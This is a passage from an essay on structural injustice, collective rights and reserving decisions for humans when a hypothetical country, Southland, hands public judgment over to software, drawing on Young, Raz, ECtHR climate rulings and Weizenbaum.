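The legal scholar Brownsword, in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, suggests that people express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing. This view leaves open what the right thing is, but it requires conditions in which people can learn to work that out and act on it. He thinks regulators should protect these moral conditions, along with a habitable planet and the basic conditions for acting with a purpose, before people start bargaining over their competing interests. He worries that a culture of reliance on smart machines could erode the moral conditions. He wants international agencies to monitor how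 machines affect these conditions, and national commissions to help each society agree on terms for using the machines.

On this view, societies could give up trial by ordeal because it was just one bad method of reaching a verdict, whereas judging is part of how people become responsible for what they do. Dignity is then the reason the state has a duty, and nobody needs to hold it as a right.

This version also avoids the problem in Wackenheim's case. The innocent burglary suspect can choose to have the program decide her case, because the state doesn't need her trial to preserve the practice of human judging. It can train judges on old cases and on the cases of people who want a human judge.

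The argument still depends on the claim that people need to judge public matters, and not just their own affairs, to develop morally, which Brownsword doesn't establish. It also leaves open how many judges would be enough. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept that means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. If Macklin was right, Southland's parliament could leave the word out of its law and require the state to keep people able to judge for themselves.

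## Structural injustice and the diffuse handover of judgment

A law requiring the state to keep people able to judge would bind only the state, but many others took part in Southland's handover. Suppliers sold the programs, managers found new uses for them, and claimants welcomed the quicker answers. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young asked who is responsible when many people help produce a bad result and none of them does anything especially wrong. She called such a result structural injustice. Her book on the subject, *Responsibility for Justice*, was unfinished when she died in 2006 and came out in 2011 (reviewed in Risse 2011).

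### Sandy's search for a flat

The book's main example, which also appears in Young's earlier lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), is Sandy, an imaginary single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to convert into condominiums. She doesn't mind much at first, because the building is falling apart and she spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. But the flats near the mall are too expensive, and the waiting list for a housing subsidy is about two years long. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive away and puts her savings into a car. Then she learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which is typical in the city. She can't pay it, and she and her children may soon be homeless.

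Nobody has cheated Sandy, and the agent who helped her search made an extra effort. Yet Young didn't think she was just unlucky, because anyone who understood the city's housing market could have predicted that some people would end up in her position. They end up there because everyone follows the usual rules and so keeps those rules in place. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because people say they are more comfortable. When enough people act on that belief, better schools and shops follow them, and rents rise. Past choices also leave physical traces, such as the route of a motorway, that limit what people can do decades later.

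Under the book's definition, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities. The same processes must also let others dominate, or give them a wide range of opportunities. The threat is enough, even if the harm never happens. If Sandy's sister lent her the deposit at the last minute, Sandy would have a home, but her children could still have ended up on the street without that loan.

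### Responsibility without blame

People usually assign responsibility by looking for someone whose action caused the harm, an approach Young called the liability model. Courts need this model, and she didn't want to replace it. But it treats a harm as a departure from a normal and acceptable background, whereas in Sandy's case the background is the problem.

Young added what she called the social connection model. Everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, including the people who suffer from it. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, since the purpose is to change the process and not to punish anyone. No individual can change a housing market, so people can only meet the responsibility by acting together. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, compare someone who accidentally spills water on another person's laptop.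 She isn't to blame, but she should still pay for the repair. (Sandy's case is harder, because it has no single spill and no repair bill.)

One worry is that this makes everyone responsible for everything, so the book offers four guides to who should do what. The first is power, so planning officials should do more than tenants. The second is privilege, because well-off renters can adapt to a fairer market without much hardship. The third is interest, because people in Sandy's position have the most to gain and often understand the problem best. The fourth is collective ability, which a tenants' association or a church has because its members already know how to act together.

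### From the supplier to the citizen

At Southland's benefits agency, automation similarly depends on a chain of people who each act reasonably. The supplier's program is accurate, and if the supplier declined to automate another kind of claim, a rival would do it. The ministry has a backlog and could put what it saves on salaries toward higher benefits. The manager of a local office has a target for waiting times, and families get their rent paid sooner when the program approves the simple cases. A caseworker who follows the program rarely gets into trouble, but if she overrules it and is wrong, she has to explain herself. A claimant whose rent is due in a few days wants a quick answer.

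These people also make it easier for one another to delegate. Because caseworkers nearly always agree with the program, the manager feels safe letting it decide alone. The ministry renews the contract because waiting times are shorter, and the renewal pays for the supplier's next version. Eventually the ministry closes the local office, and its absence then limits people's choices as the motorway does in Sandy's city. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024), a study of how algorithms affect social inequality, describes how an entire causal chain may produce injustice without anyone in it being to blame.

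*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) identifies four things that make it hard to hold anyone to account for software. Many people help make it, they treat errors as "bugs" rather than faulty work, they blame the computer, and companies own systems without accepting liability for them. All four would frustrate a claimant whom a program had wrongly refused. It is harder still to hold anyone to account for cumulative delegation, because it can happen even when every claim is decided correctly.

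By Young's guides, the ministry would owe the most because it has the most power. It could count how many decisions humans still judge across all its benefits, set aside some claims for officials to decide unaided, and refuse any contract that would make the program impossible to replace. The supplier also has power, and its profits give it another reason to act. It may be the only party in the chain that knows how much all its customers have delegated, so it could publish the total. It could also let officials decide a claim before they see the program's answer. If acting alone would lose it business, it could agree on a common standard with its rivals.

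The manager can't change national policy, but could join managers of other offices in warning the ministry that trainees no longer get enough practice. A caseworker has hardly any power by herself. If she took the time to judge each claim while her colleagues approved theirs in seconds, she might lose her job. Her union could bargain for practice time and protection for staff who overrule the program. Citizens would also owe something, such as joining a claimants' group or raising the issue at an election. Someone with savings can wait six weeks for an official's decision, so she owes more than a family about to lose its home. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* takes a similar approach to biased AI, with recommendations for people in different social positions.

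Young noticed that those with the most power to change a structure often have the most interest in keeping it. The ministry saves nearly 190 salaries by leaving things as they are, so the union and the claimants would probably have to push it to change.

### If everyone loses alike

Young's definition fits Southland only in part. Judging is plausibly one of people's capacities, and children there may never develop it. But the market that disadvantages Sandy benefits property owners and better-off renters, whereas in the version of Southland where everything goes well for sixty years, almost nobody keeps the capacity to judge and everyone gets better decisions.

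In Browne and McKeown's collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff considers whether structural injustice always requires someone to gain. He prefers to read Young's definition as describing one sufficient condition, so that a deprivation could be unjust even if nobody profited. But he also thinks some structural harms are not injustices. If everyone in a town heats their home with fallen wood, the smoke may harm them all, though nobody has treated anyone unfairly.

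For Wolff, a structural harm is unjust only if it has some further feature, such as falling on people who are already disadvantaged or upsetting plans that people had good reason to make. A Southlander who trained for seven years to be a judge, just before the courts stopped hiring, could complain that her plans were upset, but her complaint would be about her career rather than the country's loss of judgment.

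The general loss in Southland is more like the woodsmoke. Wolff sees strong reasons to act against structural harms as well as injustices, so this makes less practical difference than it might seem. But Young based shared responsibility on people's part in an *injustice*. If Southland has only a structural harm, its people may have good reasons to fix it without owing it to anyone to do so.

The definition fits a little better across generations. The people who began the handover got quicker decisions and still knew how to judge, while most of the loss of skill fell on those born later. But the later generations also got good decisions, so this is not a clear case of one group gaining at another's expense.

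### When a few people keep the power to judge

The answer changes if the loss is unequal. Suppose 300 people at the supplier and in the ministry still set the program's aims and decide what counts as income, while everyone else has lost the habit of judging. Most people then lack the means to develop their judgment, while a few have unusual scope to use theirs. This meets Young's definition of structural injustice even if the 300 are honest, because a threat of domination is enough.

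In her own chapter of the collection, McKeown explains this kind of power with an example from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg. A teacher has power over a student without threatening her, because parents, universities and employers all act on the teacher's grades. Similarly, the 300 have power over Southlanders because landlords, banks and courts all act on the program's decisions. Wartenberg's account also suggests that people can reduce this power by persuading those who act on the decisions to stop cooperating, forming an organisation that pushes back, or finding another way to get what they need. For example, a benefits office with human staff would give claimants an alternative to the program.

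But this version also shows why structural injustice can't be the whole loss. If the 300 handed their work to the program too, the gap between them and everyone else would disappear. Southland would then have less injustice by Young's definition, but even less human judgment.

Research that applies Young's ideas to AI mostly deals with gaps between groups. Himmelreich and Lim's main case is an algorithm that selected patients for extra medical care. It used the cost of treatment as a measure of need, but the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised their share of the extra care from 17.7% to over 46%. Kasirzadeh argues that current research on algorithmic fairness leaves out structural injustices. In the 2026 doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural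 Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara argues that fairness depends on a whole system of interactions and not on isolated predictions, but uses "structural" to refer to networks and rankings, which is not Young's sense.

Southland's program treats every group fairly, so these criticisms would mostly not apply to it. Himmelreich and Lim also ask whether AI has become part of society's "basic structure", a question that might apply. John Rawls held that justice is about this structure, meaning major institutions such as the constitution and the economy. If AI has become part of it, citizens can demand a justification for who controls AI, even if its decisions are fair. Himmelreich and Lim cite Iason Gabriel's argument that AI has become part of the basic structure, but leave open how best to develop a theory of justice for AI.

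### What happens to past fault

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, objected that Young lets people off too lightly. If someone has a responsibility to act and does nothing for a year, she should be at fault by the end of it. But if responsibility concerns only future action, she is never at fault, because the task always lies ahead of her.

Suppose a Southland minister learns in the fifth year after automation that the country is running out of competent reviewers but does nothing, and by the twentieth year hardly any are left. Young's guides direct attention to whoever has the power to help now, and a retired minister may have none. Nussbaum's objection is that he also did wrong by doing nothing in those years. Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, ask whether such people would have their slate "wiped clean". If so, they have little incentive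 to act today, and those who did their share may have to do more later because others did nothing.

Young had a practical reason to avoid blame, since people who feel accused tend to look for excuses or for someone else to accuse. Barry and Ferracioli reply that blaming Nike for sweatshops helped to mobilise ordinary shoppers. They also suspect that someone is to blame for Sandy's situation, since politicians decide how much to spend on social housing. Young could accept much of this, because she never rejected the liability model. She could hold the minister to account for fifteen years of inaction and still ask everyone else to help. Barry and Ferracioli think that such a change would bring her view much closer to the model she criticised, but would also make her view more convincing.

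McKeown also thinks Young is too easy on powerful people. She calls a structural injustice *pure* if nobody intended it, foresaw it or could remedy it; *avoidable* if powerful people could foresee and remedy it but fail to; and *deliberate* if they keep it going because they benefit. She holds them morally responsible in the last two cases. She regards housing problems like Sandy's as avoidable. Between 2005 and 2008, for example, a programme of free legal help in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of cases. She considers sweatshops deliberate because clothing multinationals use their power to keep labour cheap. She doubts there are any pure cases, though climate change might be one.

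*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies McKeown's scheme to the tests developers use to compare AI models, and classes the injustices it finds there as avoidable. Southland's handover would also have been avoidable for most of its history, whether it is an injustice or only a harm. The ministry could have kept enough people in practice with the equivalent of 18 full-time officials, and anyone who did the arithmetic could have foreseen what would happen otherwise. The handover would have been deliberate if the supplier had lobbied against such an arrangement to make itself harder to replace. After twenty years it might be closer to pure, because hardly anyone would still have the skill to put it right, so the best time to act is early, when there is least sign of a problem.

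Browne, the collection's other editor, explores a stricter version of Young's theory in which an injustice is structural only if nobody can trace it to particular people. Southland's case may not meet this definition, because its files contain a business case and a legal opinion for every step and show who approved each one. But they don't show which approval caused the harm, if any single one did.

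Contributing to a process may also be the wrong basis for responsibility. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that contributing is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible. A retired judge may have done nothing to bring about Southland's handover, but she could teach trainees, which is a good reason to ask her to do so. A claimant who ticked "very satisfied" on the agency's survey did contribute slightly, yet she seems to owe very little. The paper suggests that other facts explain responsibility better, such as whether people benefit from an injustice, have ties to its victims or can correct it.

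### No threshold and no enforcer

A right to human review lets a refused claimant demand a review after a decision. Under Young's account, other people also have a responsibility to act before the decision, including the supplier, the manager and the 800,000 successful claimants who have nothing to contest. This responsibility also covers choices that no claimant can appeal, such as a new definition of income.

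But Young's account sets no threshold for how much delegation is too much. The ministry could not use it to decide whether humans should judge a tenth of all claims or half of them. Young left people wide discretion over how to meet their responsibility, and Erck, in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, examines what the goal of remedying injustice then requires of each person. Risse makes the related point that, in welfare policy, agreeing that social structures shape people's lives settles very little about which programmes work or how much justice requires.

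Nobody enforces this responsibility either. A claimant can go to court if the agency denies her a review guaranteed by law, but she can't sue a caseworker for staying out of a union or a supplier for ignoring a voluntary standard. Young expected people to put pressure on one another and on governments, and she thought state institutions were often the most effective means of collective action. So a successful campaign might end in a law with penalties. Without one, a minister could publicly accept the ministry's share of responsibility and still sign the next contract.

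## Collective rights to keep human judgment

A right to keep human judgment would let someone challenge the minister's next contract in court. No individual Southlander seems to hold such a right, because each loses so little. But groups can have rights too, such as a nation's right to govern itself. A collective right rests on interests that people share as members of a group, when no single member's interest would be enough to justify the right.

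### Raz's three conditions

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of collective rights in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* quotes in full his three conditions for such a right. First, an interest of human beings must justify putting someone under a duty. Second, people must have that interest as members of a group, and it must be an interest in a public good. Third, no single member's interest in that good may be enough to justify the duty. For example, one pedestrian's interest in safe walkways can't oblige a city to build a network of them, but the shared interest of all its pedestrians might.

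Safety is the interest that most Southlanders would recognise. They are better off in a country where people would notice if the program went wrong and could manage without it. Whether this justifies a duty depends partly on the cost. The equivalent of 18 full-time officials could keep 38 people competent to review housing claims. If an official costs €60,000 a year, the total is about €1.1 million a year. A state can easily afford that, though courts and planning offices would need their own reviewers.

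The pool of competent reviewers is also a public good, as Raz requires, because it protects even people who never ask for a review. The reviewers cost €1.1 million a year, or about 11 cents per resident if Southland has ten million people. One resident could hardly demand that the state spend that much on her peace of mind, but ten million together might. Someone facing prison has much more at stake. If her interest alone justified giving her a human judge, she would have an individual right and wouldn't need a collective one.

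So an interest in human judgment can meet Raz's conditions. But Raz thought that a group's size affects whether it has a right at all, which has an awkward result. A country of 30,000 people would also need a few reviewers, at a much higher cost per person, so its people might lack a right that Southlanders have.

### Clean air and good parties

Denise Réaume argued that a right to a public good need not be a group right. A factory that pollutes a town may violate each resident's own right to clean air, because each person breathes individually. She thought group rights were rights to participatory goods, such as friendship, team games and good parties, which a person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too. A violinist may have a right to take part in an orchestra, but only the orchestra could have a right to play as an orchestra.

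Human judgment provides both kinds of good. Protection from a faulty program benefits each Southlander separately, as clean air does. Arguing a case in a jury room, or living among people who expect reasons from one another, is a participatory good, like the party. Réaume's argument supports a group right only to participatory goods. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if only groups can have rights to participatory goods, they may also have rights to other goods, such as coastal defences.

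Some common goods, such as a party, require other people to take part. *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* (Marmor, 2001) argues that people can enjoy such goods only alongside others who share the values behind them, so a right to the good would put those others under a duty to share the values. Marmor finds this duty morally disturbing in a liberal society. He does not object to a duty to promote culture, only to a duty to care about it.

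Réaume avoided this problem by directing the right at outsiders. A linguistic minority can ask the majority for schools in its language, but it can't force its own members to speak it. Similarly, Southland's government could have a duty to train judges and keep its jury rooms open, while nobody had a duty to value jury service. (Countries that make jury service compulsory only require people to turn up.)

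### Whose right it would be

The political philosopher Peter Jones distinguishes two ways a group can have a right. The group may hold it as a single entity, as a football club still does after all its original members have left. Jones describes this as "its" right. Or the members may hold it jointly, though none of them has it alone, which he describes as "their" right.

If the right belongs to Southland as a nation, it can outlast everyone now alive, and today's voters can't simply give it away. But a nation with interests of its own might override its members. A right that people hold jointly is less threatening because it rests only on their own interests, but it is also weaker. The philosopher Adina Preda notes in *Group rights and shared interests* that members can't jointly hold a right against themselves. Southlanders could hold one against the benefits agency or its supplier, which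 are organisations distinct from the people in them, but they couldn't use it to stop themselves from voting to hand over their courts.

It also matters which group holds the right. Judges or benefits officers would be easy to organise, and they know what the work involves. Raz thought that journalists' right to protect their sources rests partly on the public's interest in journalists having that right, and a profession's right to keep practising could rest on a similar public interest. But officials also want to keep their jobs, so they might resist a program that served claimants better.

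Humankind has the broadest interest in keeping human judgment, but it has no organisation that can make decisions on its behalf, and some philosophers think that only a group able to make decisions can have rights.

A people is the best candidate to hold this right, because the delegated decisions govern its members. International law already gives peoples rights, including the right of self-determination in Article 1 of both 1966 UN human rights covenants. However, a people usually speaks through its government, and in Southland the government is doing the delegating, so somebody else must also be able to speak for the people.

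### Giving the right up

If the right belongs to Southlanders jointly, a majority can presumably decide not to use it, since groups routinely bind their members by majority vote. But Engin and colleagues argue that people consent to a system of government only if they have the practical capacity to understand and shape it. Without that capacity, they only appear to consent, because they have no alternative.

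This suggests a time limit on waivers, which might lapse after five years unless voters renewed them. If Southland's voters waived their right for five years and then changed their minds, the 49 remaining reviewers could teach the next generation, but after a twenty-year waiver almost nobody could. Voters could safely renew a waiver as often as they liked if the state kept enough people practicing review throughout.

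A member of the group may also prefer the machine when everyone else wants a human. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in a speech that machines can decide routine legal questions far faster and more cheaply than humans (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). He cited a French report that recommended considering algorithms for personal injury compensation. An injured cyclist might reasonably choose a fair sum from an algorithm this week over waiting until next year for a judge's opinion.

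Group rights have a bad reputation in such cases because leaders can use them to control dissenters. People can't leave an ethnic group, or Southland, as easily as they can resign from a tennis club. The philosopher Will Kymlicka, who supports rights for cultural minorities, therefore prefers rights that protect a group from outsiders to rights that restrict its own members.

Southland can keep its officials in practice without restricting anyone's choice. They need to decide only about a tenth of the claims, so everyone else could choose the program. If too few people wanted a human, officials could practise on old claims. A choice like the cyclist's is harder to respect when it affects someone who wants a judge, such as the other parent in a custody case.

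Her choice also has to be real. Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, warned that a consent requirement would have no practical use, because organisations could get consent as routinely as they now do for cookies. He has since asked when a person or business should be able to consent to a judicial decision by machine, according to the New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026).

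### What sceptics say

Some philosophers doubt that groups can have moral rights. Michael Hartney argues that they cannot, because only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value. This objection is strongest against rights that belong to the group itself, because people who hold a right jointly need not claim that their group matters apart from its members.

Preda criticizes joint rights in particular. She argues that sharing an interest doesn't make it a weightier kind of interest, just as an orchestra playing a single note only makes that note louder. Many small interests may add up to a good reason for a duty. But then the duty comes before the right, so the right doesn't help justify it. This is a problem for Raz, who thinks that rights ground duties. She also thinks that if a good benefits people one by one, each of them has an individual right, even if nobody could justify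 the whole expense alone. In a class action, for example, many people enforce their individual rights together.

This is a strong objection where the interest is safety, since each Southlander benefits separately from a program that someone can check. But it would change little in practice. If the law can let people enforce their individual rights together, claimants can do without a group right in the strict philosophical sense. They need a duty that covers the whole pattern of decisions, and someone allowed to enforce it.

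Another objection is that a collective right duplicates democracy. If Southlanders want human judges, they can vote for them, and if they don't, the right would let a minority overrule everyone else. This is a good argument against a right that forbids delegation, but a weaker one against a right that makes the government count what it has delegated, consult people before going further, and keep enough reviewers to reverse course. Those duties help a majority decide, which elections alone may not do because they combine hundreds of issues and come years apart. Engin and colleagues similarly argue that a parliament that examines algorithmic systems only once a session is in effect reviewing a historical record.

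### The Swiss women's climate case

The European Court of Human Rights has already let an association bring a case that its members could not bring alone. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four women and an association of older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Greenpeace put the association's membership at over 2,500 women aged 64 and over. According to the court's *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, the four women's complaints were inadmissible because the women did not qualify as victims. The court accepted the association's complaint and found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life and the right of access to a court.

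To qualify, the women would have had to show that climate change exposed them to especially intense harm and that they urgently needed individual protection. According to Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Rights in Climate Cases Before the ECtHR* (2026), the association instead had to be lawfully established, be dedicated to defending human rights against climate threats, and be qualified to represent its members or other affected people.

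An association for human judgment could pass similar tests, which would largely settle who may speak for Southlanders. But it would still need a right to enforce. The court did not allow an *actio popularis*, a case that anyone may bring in the public interest. The Swiss association was defending the human rights of individuals whom climate change affected or might affect. In Southland, nobody's health or home is at risk if the program works well.

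Vos, who discussed the Swiss case in his lecture, doubted that the right to private life could protect human decision-making, even on an imaginative reading. He also doubted that the right to a fair trial could do so, because people may one day be able to show that a machine is fair and impartial. He concluded that the law would need a new foundational right.

Later cases have made the court's position less certain. In November 2025 it rejected a complaint by three people and Global 2000, Austria's largest environmental group, who wanted Austria to ban the sale of fossil fuels. *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims* (Peters, 2026) interprets the decision as denying the group standing, while commentary on Verfassungsblog interprets it as leaving the question open. The court also held that states must have an overall framework for cutting emissions but need not adopt any particular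 measure. By analogy, a court might order Southland to adopt a plan for keeping human judgment without requiring it to return housing claims to officials.

### Works councils, representative complaints and Aarhus

German works councils, which workers elect to represent them within a company, have more than a right to be consulted about new technology. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues recount in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* that the councils began under the Weimar Republic and returned after the Second World War. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021 the law has also presumed that a council needs an expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer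 pays for the expert.

This is stronger than the consultation that the Platform Work Directive requires, because the employer can't simply listen to the council and then go ahead anyway. But the council's power depends on whether the employer can use the software to monitor staff, not on how much judgment the software takes over. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they did with it. A council also represents workers, not the public, so the staff council at Southland's benefits agency (public offices have a similar system) might accept full automation in return for generous redundancy pay.

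Article 80 of the GDPR lets anyone authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, as the French drivers did in the Uber case. Countries may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a German consumer association could sue Meta under a national law of this kind without identifying a particular person whose data was involved.

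This helps claimants who don't know that a program decided their case, or who can't face an appeal. But the organisation must still argue that someone's data rights have been infringed, so it couldn't complain about Southland's lawful decisions or about a new definition of income, which involves nobody's personal data.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 environmental treaty, comes closer to what Southland needs. It gives the public rights to obtain information, take part in decisions, and go to court. Peters explains that it covers plans, programmes and general regulations made by the executive, as well as decisions about particular projects. Qualifying environmental groups can challenge breaches of national environmental law without showing that they are victims. The human rights court relied on this difference to distinguish the treaty from its own system, though its Swiss judgment mentions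 Aarhus 52 times by ClientEarth's count.

A similar treaty on automation could let Southlanders comment on the definition of income before a ministry adopted it. Timing would matter a great deal, because a ministry could buy a program first and ask the public about it later. In a case about Norwegian oil exploration, the human rights court said the public must be able to take part while all options remain open. Verfassungsblog criticises the court for then accepting that Norway could leave part of the climate assessment until after it had granted licences. Even early participation guarantees only a hearing. The Aarhus rules also don't cover legislation, so under a treaty modelled on them, Southland's parliament could still automate a whole benefit by statute.

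### Proposals for AI

Several writers have proposed collective powers over AI. In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) adapt the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents and not just experts should shape urban life. They propose giving people a say over a system's aims, data and acceptable risks through local AI councils, public audits and cooperatively managed data. They contrast this with rights to an explanation or an appeal, which mostly help individuals correct or clarify a result.

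They judge participation by Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. They find that most AI projects get no further than informing or consulting people, and they warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations invite people to take part but give them no real power.

A local council that argued over a program's aims would be exercising judgment, so the proposal would preserve some of what Southland lost. But the proposed right is a right to control AI, and a council could use it to delegate everything else to AI. Mushkani and colleagues give the right to both individuals and communities, which leaves open who prevails when they disagree.

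Clifford and colleagues instead build on Article 22 of the GDPR, treating its safeguards, including human review, as the beginnings of a right of social dialogue. They want this to develop from a tool for gig workers into a right for everyone whose data an organisation processes. They stress that a company can't make people waive these safeguards by contract, which is a strength of this approach.

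However, a claimant's dialogue with an agency is only about her own claim. Dialogue becomes social when someone can speak for many people at once, as a works council does for employees. People on housing benefit have no such body. Southland could create one by letting claimants elect representatives and giving those representatives a budget for experts.

Engin and colleagues say that individual rights to contest decisions do not amount to collective control. They want an institution that continuously monitors effects across the whole population and has the power to correct them. Such an institution would suit Southland well if it measured how much judgment humans still exercise, as well as who benefits and who is harmed.

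### The duty and who could enforce it

The most defensible collective right would therefore place duties on the state without restricting individual citizens. The state would have to publish how many decisions of each important kind still rest on human judgment, keep a minimum number of people competent to make those judgments, and consult the public before delegating more. Vos similarly suggests that people may need rights to require governments and businesses to choose openly which decisions machines may make or advise on.

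Parliament would have to set the minimum itself. Vos notes that people who bring climate cases struggle to identify exactly what they can require governments to do, and a court asked to protect "human judgment" would have even less guidance. A law requiring 38 competent housing reviewers would be much easier to enforce, and voters could change the number if it was wrong.

An association that passed tests like those in the Swiss case could take the state to court if it missed the target. Staff councils could warn the association when trainees stopped getting enough practice. But relying on associations assumes a working civil society, a weakness Verfassungsblog identifies in the climate cases. A government may restrict or dissolve the groups that would sue it. In Southland, the groups might fade away because hardly anyone remembered why human judgment had seemed important.

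A public inspector could act even if no association existed, but the government that wants to automate would probably choose the inspector and set the inspector's budget. Southland could reduce this risk by having both an inspector and associations, and by letting associations sue an inspector who failed to act. A judge could decide such a case by counting the reviewers, without deciding how much human judgment a country needs.

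## Reserving some decisions for humans

By counting reviewers, an inspector can check that Southland still has people able to judge, but those people might spend their careers on housing claims while software decides criminal cases. To prevent that, the country could create a reserved domain, a class of decisions that only humans may make, however good the software is. The EU rule that only a human may dismiss a platform worker is a small example.

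If Southland reserves criminal verdicts for humans, a person judges every defendant, including those who would never have asked for a review. The rule applies even if the program is never wrong, which is fitting because the loss it is meant to prevent can happen without any errors. But that also makes the rule hard to defend to someone who would have got a better decision from the program.

### Weizenbaum's two examples

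Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made an early case for reserving some decisions for humans. In 1966 he created ELIZA, a chatbot whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed that users thought it was intelligent. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might sometimes get them right. He thought people still ought not to give them such tasks, because computers would always reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024).

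He added that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument is weaker because it would no longer hold if someone built a wise computer. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he also distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, from choosing, which requires judgment and can include emotion.

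### Which decisions to reserve

The most familiar reason to reserve a decision for humans is that it involves coercion. When the state imprisons someone or takes away her child, she can't walk away, and many people think a human should have to face her and answer for the decision. Huq reports that in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that a computer's risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Reserving decisions that involve coercion or basic rights would keep the decisions people fear most with humans, but it might leave most benefit claims and the whole budget to software.

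Reserving irreversible decisions for humans would cover a slightly different set, such as executions and nuclear strikes. Weizenbaum wanted to reject technologies with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. One of his examples, as Stephen Downes notes, was automatic speech recognition, which Weizenbaum feared would make it easy to monitor telephone calls. Many people now use it to dictate messages, so it is hard to say in advance which steps a society will regret. Permanent mistakes are also the ones most worth avoiding, so if a program makes fewer mistakes than people do, irreversibility may be a reason to use it.

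A country could also reserve decisions about what to delegate next. If Southlanders keep control of those decisions, they have some chance of taking back the ones they have already delegated. AI companies already face this choice. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that people at these companies still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but that it is unclear which of these the companies have committed to keep in human hands. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that algorithms are often easier to correct than people once someone has identified a problem. That is a fair reason to use algorithms, as long as someone can still identify the problems.

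The need to train future judges is a reason to reserve ordinary cases for humans as well. Nobody should learn to judge by presiding over a murder trial, so a country that reserved only its gravest decisions for humans might eventually have nobody ready to make them. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that a court or hospital can adopt AI and still preserve human capacity, but only if it treats that capacity as part of the system it maintains.

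### The non-delegable core

Engin and colleagues combine several of these grounds in what they call the non-delegable core, which consists of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgments that nobody can fully specify in advance. They think a human must be present in the act of making these decisions, and that supervising from a distance or checking the results afterwards is not enough. Engin and Hand introduced the idea in an earlier paper, *The Non-Delegable Core*.

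They argue that a human must answer for the decision, and that others must be able to overrule or remove that person. Unlike Weizenbaum's argument, theirs doesn't rely on any weakness in the machine. They accept that a well-designed program may be more consistent than an office full of people, and easier to inspect and challenge. They don't think a second AI that checks the first would help, because the chain of authority would still not end with a person.

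However, people already answer for decisions they took no part in. In the older system of accountability that Engin and colleagues describe, a minister answers to parliament for everything done under her authority, though she decides very little of it herself. Parliament could remove a minister over a bad program too. So the need for accountability doesn't by itself show that a human must take part in every decision. The argument for human involvement is more convincing in cases that nobody imagined when the rules were written, where someone has to work out what a rule should mean for a particular person.

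The core of decisions reserved for humans might also be very large. Their examples include a single welfare decision, which on a strict reading would bring back all 190 of Southland's housing officials. They leave it to later work to decide where the core ends in each field.

They also apply the idea to whole patterns of decisions, which follows from their accumulation argument. For example, the monitoring institution they propose must watch and correct the overall effect of a social network's post removals, with people making the final judgments, but nobody needs to be present for each removal.

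This part of the proposal comes closer to addressing Southland's problem, and it costs far less than having an official meet every claimant. But the monitor would need a standard. If it reported every year that humans judge 1% of claims, Southlanders would still have to decide whether 1% is too low.

### Why better machines increase the pressure

Engin and colleagues argue that the better a system performs, the stronger the pressure to delegate to it, because people can no longer meaningfully second-guess it. A calculation supports them. Suppose a claim has only two possible outcomes, an official gets 90% of claims right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the program's.

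| Program's accuracy | How often the official is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 80% | 69% |
| 98% | 16% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

An official should usually trust her own judgment over the weakest program's, but she would almost always be wrong to overrule the strongest one unless she had information that it lacked. If she were conscientious, she would therefore stop using her power to overrule the strongest program, even though nobody had taken that power away. Engin and colleagues call such deference "delegation by another name". Improving the program further can't solve this problem, because the better the program is, the less reason she has to overrule it.

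People also become the slowest part of the process. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude spends around 80% of session time waiting for human input. As the AI gets faster, each remaining human step holds up more work.

Reserving decisions for humans can remove the first pressure if the official never sees the program's answer. It does not reduce the second pressure, so a country that reserves decisions has to accept that they will be slow.

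### Reservations in force

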